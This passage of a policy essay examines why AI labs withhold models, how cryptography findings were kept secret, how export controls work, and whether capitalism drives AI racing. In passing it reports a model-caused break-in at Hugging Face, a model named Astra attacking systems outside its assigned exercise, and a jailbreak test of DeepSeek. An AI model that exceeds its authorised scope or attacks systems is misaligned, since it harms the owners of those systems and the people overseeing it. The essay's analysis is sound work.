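The spokesperson's first point suggests a limit to what withholding can achieve. Refusing to sell a model removes most of the danger posed by customers, but harm caused by the model itself could still begin on the lab's own computers, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

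### The cryptography findings

Labs can also withhold what a model has discovered. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had consulted the US government closely "on what to disclose and when". They did not name any algorithm and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret. They said that the public was in no immediate danger and that newer encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics, were unaffected.

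The stated reason is danger, and Anthropic's earlier behaviour supports it. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, described how Mythos Preview had helped Anthropic's researchers weaken a new digital signature scheme and find a better attack on a simplified form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result put any system then in use at risk. Anthropic therefore published its harmless results but kept the dangerous ones secret. A lab that cared only about keeping its research from competitors would have had some reason to hide both.

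Secrecy makes the danger hard to judge. Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, said on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) objects that two companies and the officials they consult are coming to control what anyone knows about these weaknesses. Independent cryptographers can't check the findings, and hospitals can't tell which systems to replace first. But publishing the findings would give attackers the same information before defenders could act on it. Even the two labs don't expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards before 2027.

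### Telling the reasons apart

A lab's stated reason may not be its real one, but each explanation predicts something different about who gets access and when.

| Explanation | Who should get access first | What should widen access |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | People who can use the model to prevent harm, even if they pay little | Better safeguards |
| Commercial advantage | The most valuable customers | A rival's equally good model, or a way to sell without being copied |
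| Scarce computing power | Whoever pays most per token | More chips, or a model that costs less to run |
| Government request | Organisations that officials approve | Officials' consent |

Danger best explains the limits on access to models' hacking abilities. By late June, OpenAI had reported that Sol competed with Mythos Preview on a test of writing attacks while using about a third as many tokens. If Anthropic had been restricting access to protect an exclusive product, it would have had much less reason to do so after that. It has since let more organisations apply, but it still vets them.

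Anthropic also launched Fable 5 without waiting for a rival, releasing it 17 days before OpenAI previewed Sol. It had just predicted that many other companies would need 6 to 12 months to build something comparable. It may have known that OpenAI was close and wanted to sell first, but that would be a commercial reason to end the restriction, not to impose it.

Another possible commercial motive is to prevent copying. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that other developers, mostly Chinese, distil into cheap alternatives after release. Competitors can't easily distil a model that only 50 organisations may use. Fable 5 fits this explanation well because it came with a classifier against distillation. Anthropic said it added the classifier because copies might lack safeguards, but the classifier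 would also protect the company's revenue. Either motive would justify the same classifier, so its presence doesn't show which mattered more.

The choice of partners is ambiguous too. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Broadcom, are Anthropic's shareholders or suppliers. But they also run software and networks that billions of people depend on, so anyone trying to prevent cyberattacks would want their help. Another partner, the Linux Foundation, is a nonprofit. The free credits also suggest that Anthropic was not simply selling to whoever would pay the most. OpenAI gave paying users priority when it released the general version of Astra, which looks more like ordinary business than a safety measure.

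OpenAI told investors that Anthropic held Mythos back because it lacked computing power, according to Adepu in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*. OpenAI was competing for some of the same investors, but there is evidence of a shortage. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60 percent less than Mythos Preview had cost two months earlier, as one would expect if the new model were cheaper to run. Anthropic initially included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, promising to restore it when "sufficient capacity" allowed.

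A shortage of computing power probably limited how much ordinary subscribers could use the model, but it can't explain why Anthropic separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5. They are the same model at the same price, so an answer about hacking should take about as much computing power as an answer about tax law, and a lab short of chips would ration both.

Government requests explain why Sol was limited to 20 partners and why export controls applied for 18 days. They don't explain the original decision to restrict Mythos, since Anthropic later wanted to widen access faster than the White House did. Nobody outside the labs can make this comparison yet for the mathematical research models. Danger may be the reason for withholding them, as Mills's sources suggest, but they might also be too expensive to offer widely, or releasing them might reveal too much to competitors. If a lab releases one after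 publishing stronger safeguards, that will be evidence that danger was the reason, whereas a release the week after a rival's launch will point to profit.

### Are the warnings advertising?

A more cynical commercial explanation is that labs call their models dangerous in order to sell them. After the Mythos announcement, sceptics said Anthropic was using hype to attract investment, according to AInauten's *'Too powerful for the public'*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had called in the heads of major banks to discuss the model, which gave Anthropic publicity it could not have bought.

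The charge has some force. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and calling a model too powerful to release makes a company sound as though it is winning. Anthropic was also selling Claude Security, a product that finds flaws in customers' code. In August the two labs joined Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies in warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Some signatories sell defences against such attacks and stand to gain from the warning.

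But a claim that a model is dangerous can be both advertising and true, and in this case outsiders checked. According to WaveSpeed, the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's full simulation of a network takeover. Willison (2026), an independent software developer who had nothing to gain from flattering Anthropic, supports the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. *Behold Mythos!* mentions the suspicion of marketing but still considers it reasonable to restrict the full model while security teams do their work.

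Talk of danger can also cost a lab money. Anthropic lost the use of its two best products for almost three weeks after officials decided that one of them might be dangerous. It then argued that the Amazon report showed only routine defensive work. A sceptic will notice that the company stressed the model's danger when that brought it attention, then played it down when that would bring back its customers. Others could at least test its June argument by trying the same requests on the weaker models it named.

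The warnings probably did help Anthropic raise money, but the model was still dangerous. Marketing is harder to rule out for the unreleased models, since outsiders have seen little of them beyond their proofs. However, the people who told Mills about those models wanted the companies to slow down or stop, which would be odd if they were trying to market them.

### Racing with a model nobody can buy

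Anthropic has kept its limits on Mythos, which counts against the prediction that racing labs stop withholding a model once a rival releases a similar one. But this is weak evidence that Anthropic has left the race, because a lab can use a model to build the next one without selling it.

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it. According to the system card, the model did not speed up research enough to compress two years of progress into one, but Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Later models could have a much larger effect. Suppose an internal model makes a lab's researchers 50 percent faster. If the lab keeps it private for six months, they do nine months' work while a rival without such a model does six. If the lab released it, the rival could use it too. Withholding the model would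 then both protect the public from hackers and lengthen the lab's lead.

If the labs released only weaker products, each would know less about the others' progress and might hurry because it feared they were far ahead. That is a problem for those in the Axios investigation who favour keeping the most powerful models inside the companies for good.

Whether withholding counts as fettering depends on the definition. If any unused capacity is a fetter, like the bakery's idle ovens, then withholding Mythos counts. Under G. A. Cohen's relative definition, it counts only if other owners would have made better use of the model. There is a little evidence on this from 2026, when the US government intervened three times to restrict a model more than its private owner wanted. It opposed access for the 70 extra companies, cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and limited Sol to 20 partners. A different government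 might have been more generous, but this one gives no reason to think that public ownership would have made the models available sooner.

By the narrower standard used here, a limit that prevents serious harm isn't fettering, so critics need an example of a safe use that the owners blocked. A possible example is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering to about 200 organisations when it wrote that hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced tools to defend themselves. Most of those left out were presumably harmless, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell them from attackers, and the government was resisting even a much smaller expansion of access.

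Biology is a better example. When Fable 5 launched, its classifiers diverted most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, including many from people doing ordinary medical research. In September, after customers had complained about such interruptions, Anthropic cut them by 85 percent for medical and biological questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If the new filters are as safe as Anthropic believes, most of the diverted questions had been harmless, and researchers went without Fable 5's answers to them for nearly three months. Anthropic had said in June that it accepted such broad filters to release the model as soon as it could. Researchers lost out because of that hurry, but without it they might not have had access to Fable 5 that summer.

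## Is capitalism the cause, or would any rivals behave this way?

Anthropic rushed to release Fable 5 in June 2026, and three days later the US government imposed controls that took it off the market. Profit might explain Anthropic's haste but can't explain the government's controls. Both left-wing diagnoses blame capitalism for how AI develops, so it matters how much of the labs' conduct would continue without capitalism.

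At least four drivers could make a lab race or withhold. One is profit, and another is rivalry between states that each want better weapons and industries than their neighbours. Founders may also believe that the wrong people will build advanced AI unless they build it first. The last driver is organisational ambition, the wish of people in a company, an army or a university department to see it grow and win. Getting rid of shareholders would remove only the profit motive, so the most useful comparisons are with projects where that motive was weak or absent.

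### What the founders wrote to each other

OpenAI began without shareholders. Litigation has made many of its founders' early emails public, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces one that Altman sent Musk in May 2015. Altman thought that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would get start-up pay.

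Musk was particularly afraid of DeepMind. In a 2016 email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news. DeepMind seems to have been hostile to OpenAI too. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's first recruits "to try to kill it".

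OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time, but its founders already thought they were in a race. Armstrong and colleagues call this fear of a bad winner "enmity". In their two-team example, halving the enmity is enough to restore full precautions. A founder who sincerely wants to save the world from a dictator can therefore be more reckless than one who only wants to get rich.

OpenAI (2024) released more emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. It chose them to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, so they are not a neutral sample, but they show all four drivers operating in the summer of 2017. In July, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Greg Brockman replied with a three-stage plan: a nonprofit until the end of the year, then a for-profit company, and eventually a "Government project (when: ??)".

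The founders then fought over who would run the company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and hold a majority of the shares. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told him that this could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They also admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and said this was why they hadn't pressed Musk about control earlier. This is the clearest sign in the emails that the prospect of profit impaired someone's judgement.

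More often, the founders wrote about money in the emails as something they needed in order to win. Brockman reported in January 2018 that the people he had approached had an appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. In the same email he wrote that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

The founders did not start racing for profit, but this is a weaker objection to Marx than it looks, because his account of competition does not depend on greed. Once OpenAI needed billions of dollars that only investors would provide, it had to offer them a return, whatever its founders had wanted in 2015.

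OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were also each founded partly out of distrust of the leading lab at the time. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI.

### A race without shareholders

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was nearly a race without profit. The US government paid for it because physicists feared that Germany would get a bomb first. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

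The project still sacrificed safety for speed. Spent reactor fuel releases less radioactive iodine if it cools for longer before processing. The army wanted plutonium quickly, so the plant shortened the cooling time, and iodine drifted over nearby farms. The government did not disclose the releases until 1986. The Soviet Union, which had abolished private ownership of industry, behaved even worse. Stalin ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima, and from 1949 its plutonium plant dumped radioactive waste into the Techa, a river that villagers drank from.

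In both countries, some people gained from speed while others bore the danger. Lovely explains recklessness at the labs the same way, so his explanation can apply even where there are no companies or profits. The bomb-makers took more care over a danger they shared. Before the first test, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it couldn't.

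The race also continued without the rival that had prompted it. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany had no serious bomb programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for that reason, but nearly everyone else stayed, and they tested the bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered. The war with Japan and distrust of the Soviet Union gave the government reasons to continue. Many of the scientists also wanted to finish what they had begun, which is ordinary organisational ambition.

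States can slow down together too. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped nuclear testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, but two years later the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. Instruments abroad could detect most of the banned explosions, which helped. Nobody can yet detect a training run in the same way, which makes a joint slowdown harder for AI labs, whoever owns them.

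The makers of the atomic bomb were at war and had no customers, so they are an imperfect comparison for companies that sell chatbots. Their example does show that reckless racing doesn't require private ownership, but not how much private ownership adds to the recklessness.

### Does capitalism make states compete?

Marxists can reply that rivalry between states is itself a product of capitalism. In *Imperialism*, Lenin argued that the largest firms outgrow their home markets and that governments then fight over the rest of the world on their behalf.

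Some of the present contest fits this well. Transformer quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defining victory by market share. He said that winning the AI race means "the world runs on the American technology stack". *The Great AI Grift* (Glickman, Kak and Myers West, 2026) gives an older example. When Japanese chipmakers began to beat American ones in the 1980s, the American companies told Washington that national security was at stake. In 1986 the Reagan administration threatened Japan with sanctions to secure 20 percent of its chip market for US producers. Japan was an American ally, so it is hard to see what this had to do with any military threat from Japan.

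The Cold War is much harder for Lenin's theory to explain. The Soviet Union had no private firms seeking markets, yet it raced the United States to build bombs and rockets. A Marxist can say it was defending itself against a capitalist power that had already used the bomb twice. But self-defence against capitalism can't explain the quarrel between the Soviet Union and communist China. The Soviet Union withdrew its promised help with a Chinese bomb in 1959, China tested its own in 1964, and in 1969 their troops fought on the border.

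The British Trotskyist Tony Cliff answered that the Soviet Union was itself capitalist, because military competition forced the state to keep investing as if it were one enormous firm. But this makes the theory circular. If competing with other states makes a state capitalist, then capitalism can't also be why states compete. States were also rivals before capitalism, as Athens and Sparta were.

A narrower version of the Marxist reply still holds. Capitalism influences what states compete over and who does the work, even if it doesn't create the rivalry between them. The US government started the atomic race and hired companies to help, whereas AI companies built the technology first and then asked the government to treat it as a race.

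The Soviet Union is also an example of fettering without private property. In the early 1960s the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to help run the planned economy. The ministries had no shareholders to please, but they fought over control of the network to protect their own authority, and in 1970 the leadership approved only a much reduced version.

### Chinese labs

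Chinese labs are a more recent comparison, but they don't show how labs would behave outside capitalism. Moonshot and Z.AI (Zhipu) have private investors, and the state directs them mostly through plans, rules and encouragement. Those plans don't describe a race to AGI. Transformer finds no mention of AGI in the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, which is mainly about spreading AI through the economy. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government says only that the country will "explore development paths" for AGI. It has also made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-run AGI project would probably require.

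Since August 2023 the Chinese state has restrained AI companies in a way the American government generally doesn't, by requiring them to complete a security assessment before they offer many kinds of AI service to the public. Much of the assessment concerns political content, though, and protection against misuse seems weaker. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. The center belongs to a rival government, but DeepSeek publishes its weights, so others can repeat the test.

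Chinese labs also release models often. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as the latest in a series of striking open-weight models. When GLM-5.5 fell behind schedule in November 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) attributes the delay partly to American labs' defences against distillation and mentions no safety concern.

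One would expect frequent releases and thin safeguards from companies trying to catch up. Commercial competition and national rivalry explain them about equally well, so the Chinese labs' behavior can't show which matters more. But it does suggest that a stronger state doesn't by itself make labs careful about the dangers that worry Lovely.

### A border as a fetter

The US government has slowed Chinese labs far more deliberately than any investor has. For years it restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get round the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

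Law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 scores just under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned users.

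The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing. Z.AI may have to delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag behind competitors could be up to nine months.

China can't easily replace the chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of the country's largest AI data centres for Epoch AI. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to work out how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate the computing capacity inside. They put it at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre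 in the world. The 90 percent range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2.

China trails the United States far more in chips than in data centres. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, against 56 in the United States, a ratio of a little over two to one. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. They say export controls limit Huawei's most important ways of catching up.

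This is better evidence of development fettering than anything the labs' own investors have done. Moonshot has a specific next model in mind, the engineers to build it and data-centre owners willing to rent to it. It is unclear whether the model would be acceptably safe, especially if Moonshot published the weights. But if this is a fetter, private property alone doesn't explain it, because the owners on both sides want to trade, and Nvidia has called export controls "misguided".

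A Marxist could fairly answer that an export control is a relation of production, since it determines who may use the chips. The control could also serve American capital as a whole while reducing Nvidia's sales. But nationalizing Nvidia and Moonshot would not remove it, and two socialist governments that distrusted each other might well keep the same rule.

Private property does hold Z.AI back in another way, because OpenAI and Anthropic defend their models against distillation. The Business Times reports that these defences have become increasingly effective. This is the closest thing to a named case of private owners slowing a competitor's development, but it is an odd example of fettering because Z.AI wanted to copy models that private investors had paid for.

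The controls don't necessarily slow AI down worldwide, because other customers can rent the chips that Chinese labs can't. Data-centre operators in Asia were already sounding out American customers in November. American policy has also been inconsistent. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the same bureau had loosened its rules in January 2026 so that officials would consider some exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of refusing them by default. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

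### Who gains from talk of a race?

Governments also speed up their own countries' labs. Glickman and colleagues, two of whom run the research institute AI Now, list $1 billion of federal AI funding, a $1 billion loan to reopen a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres, and tax breaks for data centres. The direct funding is tiny compared with the $416 billion that four companies spent on capital projects in 2025. Permission to build and freedom from regulation are probably worth more to the labs than this funding.

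The AI Now Institute argues that companies get these favours by talking about China. Under what Glickman and colleagues call "arms-race logic", any restraint on corporate power looks unpatriotic because it seems to threaten national security. AI Now's *The AGI Mythology* adds that warnings about extinction also help the companies, by making AI look all-powerful and strengthening the case for keeping it from China.

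There is good evidence that companies use the argument this way. Transformer reports that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded it was just a sales pitch. Opponents of California's SB 1047, with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that the bill would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal.

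But companies can sincerely believe an argument that also serves their interests. Musk raised China in a private 2017 email to colleagues rather than to officials, although he was also arguing for a for-profit structure he already favoured. Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry with China. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China falls behind, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. AI Now's argument explains why companies talk about the race, but not which company will get the policy it wants.

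AI Now supports its doubts about the technology with a 2025 survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Those doubts are less convincing after the results of 2026, and the survey is now a poor reason to think the governments are competing over nothing.

More worryingly, talk of a race may create one. The US government published its AI plan during an AI conference in Shanghai. The plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said the plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

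Governments can also use rivalry between companies to loosen the limits companies set on their models. Fortune's *The Pentagon’s fight with Anthropic was the first real test* (2026) reports that after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes, OpenAI signed a contract allowing that use of its own models. Altman defended the principle of allowing all lawful uses by saying "we are not elected". The pressure came from the state, but it worked because another company wanted the contract.

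### What a nonprofit and a public lab could afford

If profit is not the original motive, a nonprofit or a government might build the same technology without seeking profit. OpenAI's emails show how quickly the nonprofit ran short of money. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to go from 600 AI chips to 5,000. He expected the expansion to cost $12 million in hardware and another $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. He estimated that Google's main AI team had about 100,000 chips. He thought AGI might take less than $10 billion of hardware in total, but the nonprofit received only about $130 million in donations over its lifetime.

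Governments can raise taxes, so they should be able to do better than a charity. The best-known recent attempt is Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities and a public supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, which comes to about 6 × 10²⁴. That is less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which had come out two and a half years earlier. The Swiss supercomputer has about 10,000 suitable chips and also serves other sciences. By then, frontier labs were using more than 100,000 chips at a time.

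Apertus is still an achievement, because its developers published their methods and data along with the weights, which frontier labs don't do. But it shows only what one small country could do with a machine it already owned. A larger government might have spent more and still failed. AI Now recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative, a billion-dollar American programme of the 1980s inspired partly by fear of Japan. It did not meet even its own goals.

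### Separating the technology from the system

Many on the left think most fears about AI are really "fears about capitalism", as the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang put it in 2021. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argues for keeping the two kinds of problem apart. Technological problems include models mixing up facts or falling for stupid tricks, while problems of capitalism include deciding who pays for the models' electricity and who gets the money they make.

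The essay's example is an AI assistant for doctors. It could give each doctor more time with patients, or managers could give one doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four. The software would be the same in both cases, and market incentives would determine which happened. The example describes use fettering without using the term, and it makes the idea easier to understand than Marx's preface does.

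The distinction also helps in judging whether racing is to blame. When Astra attacked systems outside its assigned exercise, it showed a fault that a publicly owned lab would also have to fix. Changing the owner might give engineers more time to fix it, but they would still have to work out how.

The essay's division between technological problems and problems of capitalism isn't always clear. It lists flattery as a technological problem, then explains that companies choose to train models that please their users. It also credits Chinese labs' open models to "a different political and economic system", but Meta has published weights under American capitalism, and a company that is behind has its own reasons to give a model away.

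The essay recommends steering AI towards public benefit rather than slowing it down. It proposes higher taxes on profits, stronger antitrust enforcement and charging companies for the environmental costs of AI. These measures could all help with use fettering, but none would give a lab more time to test a dangerous model. Breaking up large companies might also add competitors to the race.

It also takes China's success as proof that pledges to scale back deployment are futile. The delay to GLM-5.5 is evidence against this. Z.AI fell behind partly because it could no longer learn as easily from American models, so the pace of Chinese labs depends to some extent on what American labs release. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, their Chinese competitors would have less to copy.
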